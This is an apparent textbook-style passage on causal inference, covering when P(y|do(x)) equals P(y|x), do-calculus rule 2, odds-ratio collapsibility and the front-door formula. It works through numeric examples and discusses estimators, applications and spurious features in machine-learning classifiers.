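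Textbooks often make the stronger assumption that X is independent of all the potential outcomes jointly. Greenland and colleagues point out that estimating the effect doesn't require this. For instance, let Y_0 and Y_1 be independent fair coins, and suppose that the people who take the treatment are those for whom it makes no difference, Y_0 = Y_1. Each potential outcome is independent of X, so P(y|do(x)) = P(y|x) for both values of x. But X is not independent of the two jointly, since everyone whom the treatment would have helped or harmed went without it.

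### Are the conditions necessary?

Suppose Z is a single variable with two values, both of which occur. The covariance is then the product of the two shares, the difference in outcome rates and the difference in propensities. It is zero only if one of the differences is zero. So for a binary confounder and a given x, equality requires either that P(x|z) not vary with z or that P(y|x,z) not vary with z. If X is binary as well, equality for both values of x requires that Z be independent of X or that Y be independent of Z given X. (If X has three or more values, the propensity could be constant for one of them and the outcome rate constant for the others, so that neither condition holds for X as a whole.)

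With three values of Z the biases can cancel. Suppose a third of patients are young, a third middle-aged and a third old, that doctors treat 20%, 50% and 80% of these groups, and that 30%, 60% and 30% recover when treated. Then P(x) = 0.5 and

P(y|do(x)) = (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.4
P(y|x) = (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) / (3 × 0.5) = 0.4

Suppose age affects both treatment and recovery. Older patients are more likely to be treated, but middle-aged patients recover most often, and young and old patients recover equally often. The treated group then has too few young patients and too many old ones, but this doesn't change its recovery rate if its share of middle-aged patients matches the population's. The same holds for the untreated group. If 10% of young, 40% of middle-aged and 10% of old untreated patients recover, and a third of both the population and the untreated group is middle-aged,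 then P(recovery | untreated) and P(recovery | do(untreated)) are both 0.2.

Biases from separate confounders can cancel in the same way. For example, older patients might take a drug more often and recover less often, while richer patients take it more often and recover more often. Greenland and colleagues conclude that a difference between the groups in some factor that affects the outcome is necessary but not sufficient for confounding.

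### Stable and incidental absence of confounding

The cancellation in the age example depends on the exact numbers. If doctors start treating 50% of old patients instead of 80%, P(y|x) becomes 0.425, but P(y|do(x)) stays at 0.4 because the effect of treatment on each age group has not changed. By contrast, if Y is independent of Z given X, the equality holds however treatment depends on Z. If Z is independent of X, the equality holds however Z affects recovery.

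Pearl (2013), in *Simpson's Paradox, Confounding, and Collapsibility*, a chapter of his book *Causality*, distinguishes stable from incidental absence of confounding. The absence is stable, relative to a set of assumptions, if P(y|x) = P(y|do(x)) in every model that satisfies them. These are usually the assumptions of a causal graph, so the equality must hold however strong or weak the effects along the arrows are. The absence is incidental if the equality holds only because the numbers happen to balance. Greenland and Pearl call independences that arise this way "unstable" or "unfaithful".

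Researchers commonly disregard incidental cancellation because it needs an exact coincidence. If we drew the propensities and recovery rates at random from a continuous distribution, the chance of exact cancellation would be zero. However, approximate cancellation is quite possible, and in a finite sample we couldn't tell it from exact cancellation.

### Rule 2 of the do-calculus

The do-calculus is a set of three rules, due to Pearl, for replacing expressions that contain do with others that contain fewer or none. Rule 2 states when we can exchange an action for an observation. In the notation used here, and following the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus*, it is

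P(y|do(k), do(x), w) = P(y|do(k), x, w)

if K and W together d-separate Y from X in the graph that we get by deleting all arrows into K and all arrows out of X. K stands for any variables that someone has already set, and W for any that we have observed. If both are empty, the rule becomes

P(y|do(x)) = P(y|x)

if X and Y are d-separated, with nothing conditioned on, once we delete the arrows out of X.

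Deleting these arrows removes every effect of X, so any remaining association between X and Y must come through backdoor paths. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) therefore restates the rule as requiring that no backdoor path from X to Y be open, given the actions and observations in question. The ice cream graph fails because X ← Z → Y remains after the deletion. The blood pressure graph passes because no arrow enters the drug. If W is temperature, the ice cream graph also passes, which justifies writing P(y|do(x),z) = P(y|x,z) in the backdoor formula.

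With nothing conditioned on, a path is open only if it has no collider. An open backdoor path therefore means that some variable causes X and also causes Y by a route that avoids X, or that Y causes X. If neither holds, the rule guarantees that P(y|do(x)) = P(y|x) for every x.

We can see why the rule works by adding to the graph a variable F that records how X got its value. Philip Dawid calls this variable a regime indicator in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014). F is "idle" when X arises naturally, and otherwise equals the value to which someone set X. Its only arrow goes to X. Dawid defines "no confounding" as independence of Y from F given X, which means that once we know X = x, the distribution of Y is the same whether x occurred naturally or was imposed. Conditioning on X blocks the paths from F through X to X's effects. But X is a collider on any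 path such as F → X ← Z → Y, so conditioning on X connects F to Y if there is an open backdoor path. If there is none, Y is independent of F given X, and P(y|do(x)) equals P(y|x).

Dawid derives the two conditions on Z in the same framework, without potential outcomes. He starts with a variable that has the same distribution in every regime and leaves no confounding once we condition on it. If either its arrow to X or its arrow to Y is missing, Y is independent of F given X, and we can ignore the variable. Data from the idle regime alone can't show that this independence holds, because the independence is a comparison between regimes. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (Liu and Xie, 2025) makes the same point about unconfoundedness.

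### In what sense is the graph condition necessary?

In the age example, rule 2 doesn't apply because the path X ← Z → Y is open, yet P(y|do(x)) equals P(y|x). So the graph condition is necessary only if we want the equality to hold in every model that shares the graph.

To prove this for the simple case, suppose the graph has an open backdoor path through a common cause W. We can build a model on the graph in which the equality fails. Let W be a fair coin, and let each variable on the path copy the one before it, starting from W, except that X matches its predecessor only 90% of the time. Let all other arrows have no influence, including any from X towards Y. Then P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.5, but P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.9. If Y causes X instead, let Y be the coin, and the numbers are the same.

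Mao and Little (2025), in *Front-Door Reducibility*, prove the corresponding lemma for all three rules of the do-calculus, a result they say earlier work had already established. If the equality in a rule holds in every model compatible with the graph, then the graph satisfies the rule's d-separation condition. They prove the contrapositive by noting that if the d-separation fails, some distribution on the altered graph makes the two variables dependent. They then construct a structural causal model on the original graph that has this distribution after the intervention, so the equality fails in that model. They also warn, in connection with the front-door formula, that agreement in one empirical distribution does not establish the graph condition.

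The do-calculus is also complete, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. This means that if the graph lets us compute an interventional probability from observational ones, we can do so by applying the three rules in some sequence. The rules may still not derive an equality that holds only by numerical coincidence.

### Separating the natural value from the value set

Single-world intervention graphs, which Thomas Richardson and James Robins introduced in 2013, include the value X would have taken without the intervention, which P(y|do(x)) leaves out. They split the node X into two. One, still called X, is the value that X takes naturally, and it keeps the arrows that enter the original node. The other, A, is the value that takes effect, and it keeps the arrows that leave the original node. In a trial that gives everyone the drug, A is "drug" for all patients, while X is whether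 each patient would have chosen it.

Analysts have mostly used these graphs to reason about potential outcomes. Bartels (2026), in *Single World Intervention Graphs as Distributions*, follows a suggestion of Richardson and Robins and reads them as describing two probability distributions over the same variables. In the observed distribution P, A always equals X. In the interventional distribution Pₘ, A is fixed at x and X varies as it would have anyway. Equality then follows in three steps:

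Pₘ(y | A = x) = Pₘ(y | A = x, X = x)
= P(y | A = x, X = x)
= P(y | X = x)

The first step requires Y to be independent of X given A in the interventional distribution. The second step follows from consistency. The third holds because A and X are the same in the records.

The first step fails when there is confounding. If everyone took the drug in the gender example, 78% of those who would have chosen it would recover, compared with 88.5% of the others, so a patient's natural choice would still predict recovery even though it no longer determined treatment. Bartels derives the backdoor formula in the same way, but assumes the independence only within levels of Z and then averages over P(z).

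We check the same paths in the split graph as in rule 2. The node for X's natural value has no outgoing arrows, just as X has none after the deletion in rule 2, so only backdoor paths can connect it to Y.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"There is no confounding" can mean that P(y|do(x)) = P(y|x) for one value of x, that it holds for all values of x, that it holds within each level of Z, or only that P(y|x) gives the correct average effect. Equality for all values of x implies equality for any one value and a correct average effect, but otherwise one of these claims can be true while another is false.

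P(y|do(x)) may equal P(y|x) for one value of x but not for another. Suppose 10% of patients are allergic to a drug, and doctors give it to 10% of allergic patients and 50% of the others. On the drug, 20% of allergic patients and 80% of the others recover. Without it, half of each group recover. The allergy makes no difference to patients who don't take the drug, so P(y|do(no drug)) = P(y|no drug) = 0.5. But 78.7% of those who took the drug recovered, while 74% would recover if everyone took it.

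The raw difference in this example, 28.7 points, is still the drug's causal effect on those who took it, because without it they would have recovered at the same 50% rate as those who didn't take it. The effect on the whole population is 24 points. Greenland and colleagues stress that the same comparison can be confounded for one target population and unconfounded for another.

Conditioning can also give the correct average effect when it gets both recovery probabilities wrong. Let Z be a fair coin that raises the probability of treatment from 0.2 to 0.8. Z raises the recovery rate from 0.5 to 0.7 among treated patients and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3 among untreated patients. Conditioning overstates recovery by 0.06 for both treatments, so the difference is the correct 0.2. These estimates are enough to choose the better treatment, but they overstate how many patients will recover.

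| Example | Treated: observed | Treated: set | Untreated: observed | Untreated: set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.780 | 0.833 | 0.826 | 0.779 |
| Allergy | 0.787 | 0.740 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Equal errors | 0.660 | 0.600 | 0.460 | 0.400 |
| Three age groups | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Equality within levels of Z neither implies overall equality nor follows from it. In the gender example, equality holds for men and for women but fails in the combined data. In the friendship example, equality can hold overall but fail among friends. Suppose half of all people are civic-minded, and two people become friends only if both are civic-minded or neither is. The first person's engagement (X) matches their character 90% of the time and has no effect on the second person's (Y), which always matches the second person's character. Over all pairs, P(Y=1|X=1) = P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.5. Among friends,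 P(Y=1|X=1) is 0.9, but making the first person engaged would leave the second person's probability of engagement at 0.5. The covariance identity doesn't apply to friendship, because friendship alone is not a valid adjustment set here.

Even if the equality holds for all x within all levels, it describes distributions and does not determine what happens to individuals. Greenland and colleagues imagine a treatment that cures half of a population and harms the other half, so that half of the patients have a good outcome whether everyone is treated or no one is. A perfect comparison would find no effect, although the treatment changes every patient's outcome.

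### Odds ratios that change without confounding

Analysts sometimes test for confounding by checking whether an estimate changes when they adjust for Z. An estimate that doesn't change is called collapsible over Z. This check can mislead for odds ratios, which are common in medicine because logistic regression produces them. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio divides the odds under treatment by the odds without it. Adjusting for Z can change this ratio when there is no confounding, or leave it the same when there is.

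Greenland and colleagues give an example in which Z has two equally common values and is independent of treatment:

| | Z = 1 | Z = 0 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate, treated | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Response rate, untreated | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.25 |

There is no confounding, since Z is independent of treatment and nothing else differs between the treatment groups. P(y|do(x)) therefore equals P(y|x) for both treatments, and the causal odds ratio for the whole population is 2.25. Within each of the two levels of Z, however, the causal odds ratio is 2.67.

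Neither figure is biased. The overall risk difference is a weighted average of the differences within levels of Z, so it lies between them. Odds are a nonlinear function of probability, and the overall odds ratio is generally not an average of the odds ratios within levels of Z. If Z is independent of treatment but predicts the outcome, the odds ratios within its levels are further from 1 than the overall odds ratio, unless the overall odds ratio is 1.

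An odds ratio can also be confounded even when adjusting for Z leaves it unchanged. Greenland and colleagues add 500 people with Z = 0 to the untreated group, which had 1,000 people at each level of Z. Only 40% of the untreated now have Z = 1, their overall response rate falls to 0.36, and the unadjusted odds ratio becomes 2.67, the same as at each level of Z. But the effect of the treatment on the odds for the treated population is still 2.25, so the unadjusted odds ratio is confounded. The odds ratio is collapsible here because Z is independent of treatment given the outcome, which is a different condition from independence of Z and treatment.

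This conflict does not arise for risk differences and risk ratios if Z is valid and we average over its levels with the population's weights. Adjustment then changes the estimate only if there is confounding. In a logistic regression, however, adding a strong predictor of the outcome usually moves the coefficient of a randomised treatment away from zero, and this change is not evidence that the randomisation failed.

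## What does the front-door formula assume, and when does it give the same answer as conditioning?

If an unmeasured cause U affects both X and Y directly, no set of measured variables can block X ← U → Y, so we cannot use the backdoor formula. The front-door formula, which Pearl published in 1995, can still give P(y|do(x)) in some of these cases. It needs a measured mediator M that carries the whole effect of X on Y and that U affects only through X. We work out the effect of X on M and the effect of M on Y separately, then combine them.

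The simplest graph has the arrows X → M → Y and X ← U → Y. In *The Effects of Interventions*, a variable or set of variables M satisfies the front-door criterion if

- M intercepts every directed path from X to Y,
- no backdoor path from X to M is open, and
- X blocks every backdoor path from M to Y.

The derivation has two steps. For the effect of X on M, the only backdoor path is X ← U → Y ← M, and the collider Y closes it. By rule 2 of the do-calculus,

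P(m|do(x)) = P(m|x)

So for this half of the problem, intervening reduces to conditioning, although U confounds X and Y.

For the effect of M on Y, the only backdoor path is M ← X ← U → Y. X blocks it and is not a descendant of M, so X is a valid adjustment set:

P(y|do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y|m,x′) P(x′)

Here x′ runs over all the values of X, whereas x is the one value that we set. Chaining the two results gives the front-door formula:

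P(y|do(x)) = Σ_m P(m|do(x)) P(y|do(m))
= Σ_m P(m|x) Σ_x′ P(y|m,x′) P(x′)

The chaining itself relies on the graph. The law of total probability gives P(y|do(x), m) where the first line has P(y|do(m)), and Mao and Little get from one to the other in two steps. First, once we set X, observing M = m tells us the same about Y as setting M to m, because M and Y have no common cause apart from X and its causes. Second, once we set M, also setting X doesn't affect Y, because X affects Y only through M.

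Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024) state the same conditions in terms of potential outcomes in *The Paper of How*, a guide to the front-door method for economists. Y_mx is the outcome if M were m and X were x, and M_x is the value M would take if X were x. The conditions are that Y_mx does not depend on x, that M_x is independent of X, and that among people with the same X, the average of Y_mx does not depend on their actual value of M.

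### The smoking example

Before 1970 the tobacco industry argued that a gene might cause both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. If so, smokers would have more cancer even if smoking were harmless. Nobody had measured the gene, so no one could adjust for it. The textbook supposes that a study also recorded tar deposits in the lungs, and invents data for 800,000 people at high risk of cancer (the counts are in thousands):

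| | Smokers: cancer | Non-smokers: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Tar | 57 of 380 (15%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| No tar | 2 of 20 (10%) | 342 of 380 (90%) |
| All | 59 of 400 (15%) | 361 of 400 (90.25%) |

The industry could point out that smokers have a far lower cancer rate than non-smokers, both overall and at each level of tar. Its opponents could reply that 95% of smokers have tar, compared with 5% of non-smokers, and that in both groups the cancer rate is five percentage points higher among people with tar.

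The graph settles the dispute in favour of the opponents. Half the people smoke, so the effect of tar is

P(cancer|do(tar)) = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.55
P(cancer|do(no tar)) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.50

and the effect of smoking is

P(cancer|do(smoke)) = 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.5475
P(cancer|do(not smoke)) = 0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.5025

Smoking therefore raises the cancer rate by 4.5 points, from 50.25% to 54.75%, but with conditioning it appears to lower the rate from 90.25% to 15%. The textbook's figures are deliberately absurd, to surprise readers. In real data we would expect smokers to have more cancer, and we would use the formula to measure how much of the excess smoking causes.

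### What goes wrong when a condition fails

Suppose X has a second route to Y, like the drug's toxicity in the blood pressure example. If we take low blood pressure as M, the front-door formula gives recovery rates of 85.5% with the drug and 75.6% without it, but the correct rates are 82.6% and 78.0%. The formula gives a benefit of 9.9 percentage points instead of 4.6 because it includes the drug's effect through blood pressure but not its toxicity.

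Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, prove that if some directed path from X to Y avoids M, the front-door formula is wrong for at least one distribution on the graph. Their proof uses a distribution in which X affects Y but M is unrelated to both. The formula then gives P(y) for every value of x, which wrongly implies that X has no effect on Y.

A common cause of X and M invalidates P(m|do(x)) = P(m|x). Let X be smoking and M be tar, and suppose smoking left no tar but half of all people worked in a dirty trade. In that trade 90% smoke and 90% have tar from the air, while among everyone else 10% smoke and 10% have tar. Cancer develops in 90% of people with tar and 10% of people without it. Smoking then has no effect on cancer, and half the population would get cancer whether everyone smoked or nobody did. But 82% of smokers have tar, and the front-door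 formula gives a cancer rate of 75.6% for smoking and 24.4% for not smoking.

A common cause of M and Y leaves a backdoor path open when we adjust for X, which invalidates the expression for P(y|do(m)). Wu and Robeva give a small counterexample. Let X and W be fair coins, let Y equal W, and let M be a random pick from the four values 0, 1, X and W. X has no effect on Y, so P(Y=0|do(X=0)) is 1/2, but the front-door formula gives 8/15. M is a collider between X and W, so X and Y are dependent given M.

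These failures are the usual objection to the smoking example. Bellemare and colleagues cite the economist Guido Imbens and others, who point out that smoking may cause cancer through routes other than tar, and that a hazardous workplace may cause both tar deposits and cancer.

The front-door assumptions are easier to believe in the textbook's pharmacy exercise. The pharmacy sells a drug in a fresh bottle for $10 and in a three-year-old bottle for $1. The active ingredient has broken down in 95% of the old bottles and 5% of the fresh ones. People who buy old bottles recover more often, but the customer in the exercise buys a fresh one. Customers who choose the expensive bottle may be sicker, which would confound X (the bottle) with Y (recovery). But customers cannot see whether their own bottle still works, so their health affects M (the ingredient) only through their choice of bottle. If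 the drug also acts only through its ingredient, all three front-door conditions hold.

### Why every combination of X and M must occur

The formula uses P(y|m,x′) for every combination of m and x′, so the textbook requires P(x,m) > 0. In the smoking data, the result depends heavily on the rates in two small groups, the 20,000 smokers without tar and the 20,000 non-smokers with it.

Suppose that half of people smoke, that every smoker has tar and no non-smoker does, and that 15% of smokers and 90% of non-smokers have cancer. In one model that fits these data, there is no gene, and tar accounts for the whole difference by preventing cancer. In another, tar does nothing, and a gene that affects both smoking and cancer accounts for the whole difference. Both models satisfy the front-door criterion, but P(cancer|do(smoke)) is 15% in the first and 52.5% in the second. So M (tar) has to vary among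 people with the same X (smoking), and whatever makes it vary must not affect Y (cancer) except through M.

If only some combinations are missing, we may still be able to find the effect for part of the population. Under the front-door conditions, the distribution of Y_x among people whose observed treatment was x′ is

P(Y_x = y | X = x′) = Σ_m P(m|x) P(y|m,x′)

In the smoking table, 14.75% of smokers have cancer, and 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 10.25% would have it if they had not smoked. Among non-smokers, 90.25% have cancer, and 94.75% would have it if they had smoked. Averaging the two rates under smoking, 14.75% and 94.75%, gives the 54.75% found above.

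Only the outcome rates of smokers appear in the calculation for smokers. If non-smokers never had tar, we could therefore still calculate the effect of smoking on smokers, though not on the population. Economists call this pattern one-sided non-compliance, and it is common in programmes that people have to join before they can receive a service. For a binary X and M it simplifies the effect on the treated to

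P(M=1|X=1) × [P(y|M=1,X=1) − P(y|M=0,X=1)]

which compares people who joined and received the service with people who joined and did not.

### When the formula collapses to conditioning

We can write P(y|x) as a sum over the mediator as well:

P(y|x) = Σ_m P(m|x) P(y|m,x)
P(y|do(x)) = Σ_m P(m|x) Σ_x′ P(y|m,x′) P(x′)

Unlike the backdoor formula, the front-door formula uses the same weights as conditioning, P(m|x), but different rates. Conditioning uses the rate among people who had x, while the front-door formula uses an average over everyone.

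If Y is independent of X given M, that is P(y|m,x′) = P(y|m) for every x′, the difference vanishes:

Σ_m P(m|x) Σ_x′ P(y|m,x′) P(x′)
= Σ_m P(m|x) P(y|m) Σ_x′ P(x′)
= Σ_m P(m|x) P(y|m)
= Σ_m P(m|x) P(y|m,x)
= P(y|x)

The third line holds because the P(x′) sum to 1, and the fourth uses the independence again.

For a binary X, with x″ as the other value, subtracting the two sums gives the size of the gap:

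P(y|x) − P(y|do(x)) = P(x″) Σ_m P(m|x) [P(y|m,x) − P(y|m,x″)]

In the smoking data, the cancer rate is 80 percentage points lower for smokers than for non-smokers at both levels of tar. Half the sample are non-smokers, so conditioning on smoking gives a cancer rate 0.5 × 80 = 40 points lower than the front-door formula does (14.75% instead of 54.75%).

The bracketed differences could have opposite signs at different levels of M and cancel for one value of x. If M is also binary and X affects it, they can't cancel for both values. The two differences then have different weights for smokers and non-smokers, and both weighted sums are zero only if each difference is zero. Under these conditions, conditioning gives the same answer as the front-door formula for every x if and only if Y is independent of X given M.

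Unlike ignorability, this independence can be checked in the records. If the front-door conditions hold, any association between X and Y among people with the same M must come from U, so we can tell from the data whether U confounds X and Y. But the formula gives the same answer as conditioning whenever this independence holds, even if the front-door conditions fail. In the dirty trade, cancer is independent of smoking given tar, so both methods give 75.6% for smokers, which is wrong because smoking has no effect there.

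### Recent extensions of the criterion

Like the backdoor criterion, the front-door criterion is sufficient but rejects some cases in which its formula is correct. Wu and Robeva's paper, from April 2026, relaxes it. They keep the requirement that no backdoor path from X to M be open, and replace the other two with a single condition: once we condition on M, no path that starts with an arrow out of X may reach Y. (If X is a set of variables, this applies only to paths that do not pass through a second member of the set.)

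The new version covers sets of mediators that share a hidden cause. Suppose an unmeasured workplace hazard leaves both tar and asbestos fibres in the lungs, and each of these causes cancer. Conditioning on smoking does not block the backdoor path from tar through the hazard and the fibres to cancer, so the original criterion fails. But if we treat tar and fibres together as M, conditioning on the fibres blocks the path and the formula is correct. The formula would still be wrong if the hazard also caused cancer other than through tar or fibres.

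Wu and Robeva prove that their condition on paths out of X is necessary, in the sense that violating it makes the formula fail for some distribution on the graph. Their condition on backdoor paths from X to M is not necessary. In their example, X₁ ← X₂ → M → Y with a joint intervention on X₁ and X₂, the open path X₁ ← X₂ → M violates this condition. But Y is independent of both treatments given M, so the formula reduces to P(y|x₁,x₂), which is correct because the graph has no hidden causes. Finding a criterion that is both necessary and sufficient, as exists for backdoor adjustment, remains an open problem.

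Mao and Little's reducibility criterion, from late 2025, tests whether a large graph becomes a front-door graph if we merge several variables into one cause and several into one mediator. The merged variables must satisfy the three conditions, except that the other mediators may help X block the backdoor paths from each mediator to Y.

In one of Mao and Little's graphs, an intervention sets both X and a second variable K. A general algorithm for finding causal effects returns a product of seven factors summed over seven variables. Merging X and K reduces this to the ordinary front-door formula with a single mediator. Their search procedure finds a suitable grouping whenever one exists, though the number of candidate groupings can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

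When X is merged with other variables into one cause, the formula gives the effect of setting them all together, which does not help someone who can change only X. In one example, no choice of mediators works for X alone, and the method succeeds only after merging X with another variable. Some graphs also do not reduce to a front-door graph, even though the general algorithm can still find the effect of X.

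### Estimating the formula from data

Bellemare and colleagues recommend two linear regressions, since economists already use them. The effect is the coefficient on X from regressing M on X, multiplied by the coefficient on M from regressing Y on M and X. In the smoking data, smokers are 90 percentage points more likely to have tar, and tar raises the probability of cancer by 5 percentage points, so the effect is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, as before. This method is exact here because tar raises the probability of cancer by the same amount in smokers and nonsmokers.

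When X, M and Y have measured common causes W, we apply the formula within each level of W and average the results over P(w). The direct approach is to fit models of X, M and Y and substitute them into the formula. This is difficult when M is continuous or consists of many variables, because it requires the whole distribution of M given X and W. An estimator by Isabel Fulcher and colleagues is doubly robust, meaning that in large samples it is correct if either the model of M is right or the models of X and Y both are. But it still requires the distribution of M, and it can return impossible estimates, such as a probability above 1.

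Guo, Benkeser and Nabi (2023), in *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model*, address both problems. Some of their estimators replace the distribution of M with ratios of probabilities or with further regressions, and some adjust the fitted models to keep the estimates within range. All can use machine-learning models for the components.

These estimators still assume the front-door conditions, now within levels of W, along with consistency and positivity for X and M at every level of W. Better models do not make these assumptions more likely to hold. Guo and colleagues note that the assumptions cannot be tested with data on X, M, Y and W alone, but that an "anchor" can help. An anchor is a variable that precedes treatment and is associated with it but does not affect Y directly. With an anchor, the front-door graph implies a constraint that can be checked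 against the data.

An average effect may hide differences between people, so Jung (2025), in *Debiased Front-Door Learners for Heterogeneous Effects*, estimates how the front-door effect varies with W. His example is the effect of a seat-belt law (X) on deaths (Y) through seat-belt use (M). One of his two methods calculates a substitute outcome for each record and regresses it on W. The average of this substitute outcome at each w equals the effect at that w. The other method estimates the effects of X on M and of M on Y for each w and combines them.

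Jung assumes that X and M are binary, that their probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, and that the component models are fitted on different records from the final regression. Errors in the component models then enter the result as products. If each model's error shrinks like n^(−1/4) in a sample of n records, their joint contribution can shrink like n^(−1/2). He warns that this does not make it safe to get one of the models badly wrong.

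Designers of some attention layers in neural networks also use the front-door formula, which a later section examines.

### Applications and experimental benchmarks

A good test of the front-door method is to apply it to observational data on a treatment that an experiment has also evaluated. Glynn and Kashin did this in *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators* with the National JTPA Study, an evaluation of a job training programme in the United States that included both a randomised experiment and a comparison group from outside it. X is signing up, M is receiving training, and Y is earnings over the following 18 months. Nobody could receive training without signing up, so the front-door estimate uses only people who signed up and compares those who were trained with those who were not.

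The two groups probably differ in other ways. If X affects Y only through M, and X and M have no hidden common cause, the bias equals the share of participants who received training times the difference in what the two groups would have earned without the programme. Glynn and Kashin expected this bias to be positive for adult men, which would make the plain front-door estimate too high.

One correction to the front-door estimate subtracts the same comparison made before the programme began. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of participants received training and later earned $3,000 more than those who did not, but had earned $1,000 more before the programme. The plain front-door estimate is 0.6 × $3,000 = $1,800, and the corrected one is 0.6 × $2,000 = $1,200. The correction works if the earnings gap between the two groups would have stayed the same without the programme. If the gap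 would have narrowed, the corrected estimate is too low and the plain one is too high, so the true effect lies between them.

Glynn and Kashin report that these techniques can recover the experimental benchmark. This is notable because earlier work on the same study, which matched participants to non-participants, had come close to the benchmark only with detailed histories of people's jobs and earnings. Bellemare and colleagues describe the agreement more cautiously, as close but not exact. They also point out that Glynn and Kashin do not think the front-door assumptions hold for job training. The result therefore supports the corrected estimator more than the original formula. In *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding* (2018), Glynn and Kashin argue that the front-door estimate can be useful even when its assumptions fail, because we can compare its bias with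 that of ordinary adjustment and sometimes narrow the range of possible effects.

They also applied the corrected method to early in-person voting in Florida in 2008. They compared people who voted early in person with people who did not, then subtracted the same difference among voters who had cast absentee ballots at the previous election, for whom early voting should have made little difference. They found some evidence of a small increase in turnout, whereas other researchers had reported a decrease. There is no experiment to check these findings against.

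Bellemare and colleagues looked for a case in which the original front-door conditions hold. Uber and Lyft passengers can agree to share a ride in return for a lower fare, and drivers commonly believe that sharing lowers tips. Here X is agreeing to share, M is actually sharing, and Y is the tip. Passengers who agree may be more frugal, which would confound X and Y. But whether they actually share depends on the company's algorithm and on who else is travelling the same way.

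The analysis compares trips with the same origin and destination in the same two-hour period, and controls for the full fare, to make M as good as random among passengers who agree to share. These controls account for events such as the end of a baseball game at Wrigley Field, when many people want rides at once and both the chance of a match and the kind of passenger may change. Passengers who decline to share never do, so the result is the effect on passengers who agreed.

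The lower fare could be a second route from X to Y, since passengers might tip less or more generously because the ride was cheap. Bellemare and colleagues therefore measure the tip as a percentage of the full fare, and find consistent results for the tip amount and for whether the passenger tipped. They conclude that most of the negative association between agreeing to share and tipping comes from the kind of passenger who agrees, and that ride-hailing companies might raise drivers' tips on shared rides by making sharing the default. No experiment has assigned passengers to agree or decline, so the credibility of this estimate depends on how well the algorithm and the controls satisfy the front-door conditions.

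## Do causal and confounding features have to be independent for conditioning to be enough?

Many machine-learning methods divide a model's input into causal features C, which determine the label, and confounding features S, which are associated with the label but the designer does not want the model to use. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) gives the example of telling sea turtles from tortoises in photos. C is the animal's shell and feet, and S is the background, which is blue water for most sea turtles but not for most tortoises.

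C is now the treatment, S is a candidate adjustment set, and the outcome Y is the recorded label, not the model's prediction. Designers often try to make C and S independent so that P(y|c) will equal P(y|do(c)). Whether this is necessary, or even useful, depends on how S and Y are connected.

Suppose we have 1,000 records in which C, S and Y are each 0 or 1:

| | S = 1: records with Y = 1 | S = 0: records with Y = 1 | All |
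|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 360 of 370 (97%) | 40 of 130 (31%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| C = 0 | 90 of 130 (69%) | 10 of 370 (3%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

C and S are dependent, since 74% of records with C = 1 have S = 1, compared with 26% of the other records. Conditioning gives P(Y=1|C=1) = 0.80. Half of all records have S = 1, so adjusting for S gives 0.5 × 0.973 + 0.5 × 0.308 = 0.64. Five of the following six causal graphs can produce exactly these records, but they imply different effects of setting C to 1.

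| Causal graph | Conditioning on C | Adjusting for S | P(Y=1) after setting C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S does not affect Y | correct | correct | cannot produce these records |
| S affects Y | correct if C and S are independent | correct | 0.64 |
| A hidden factor affects C and Y, and S is a proxy for it | generally wrong | removes part of the error | 0.50 |
| Y affects S | correct | wrong | 0.80 |
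| Y affects C | wrong | wrong | 0.50 |
| Someone selected the records by S and Y | depends on the selection | generally wrong | 0.80 |

### S does not affect the label

Suppose that Y depends only on C and on background factors that affect nothing else. C and S may still be dependent, for example because one affects the other or because a hidden factor affects both. In photo datasets, the dependence usually comes from how people collected the photos. A path that starts with an arrow into C can reach S, but it can't continue to Y without passing through C again. So no backdoor path is open, and P(y|do(c)) = P(y|c) however strongly C and S are associated.

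Adjusting for S does no harm here, because Y is independent of S given C. The adjustment still requires positivity, which fails if every sea turtle in the data is at sea.

S can nevertheless be a good predictor of the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives the example of restaurant reviews, where mentions of pizza tend to go with positive opinions and mentions of sushi with negative ones. Swapping the words would not change what the reviewer thought of the meal. For P(y|c), the relevant test is whether S still predicts Y among cases with the same C. In the 1,000 records it does (97% against 31% when C = 1), which rules this graph out.

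### Why models can fail even when the two probabilities agree

Much of the work on splitting features concerns graph neural networks, whose input is itself a graph, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Causal Relationships Learning in Graph Neural Networks*, prove the equality for this setting. They first suppose that the input G consists only of C and noise unrelated to the label, and that anything that influences G is independent of Y given G. Then no backdoor path connects C and Y, and

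P(y|do(G)) = P(y|do(c)) = P(y|c) = P(y|c, noise) = P(y|G)

so a network that fits P(y|G) perfectly has also learned the causal effect.

Gao and colleagues then add confounding features S, which are associated with Y but don't affect it. P(y|do(c)) still equals P(y|c), by the same argument. They conclude that training on the whole input still fails, because the network fits P(y|c,s), which they take to differ from P(y|c). But an association between S and Y doesn't imply that difference. In a later proof they assume that S adds no information about Y once C is known, which makes the two equal. Under that assumption, a network that reads C perfectly would learn P(y|c) from the whole input, given unlimited data covering every combination of C and S.

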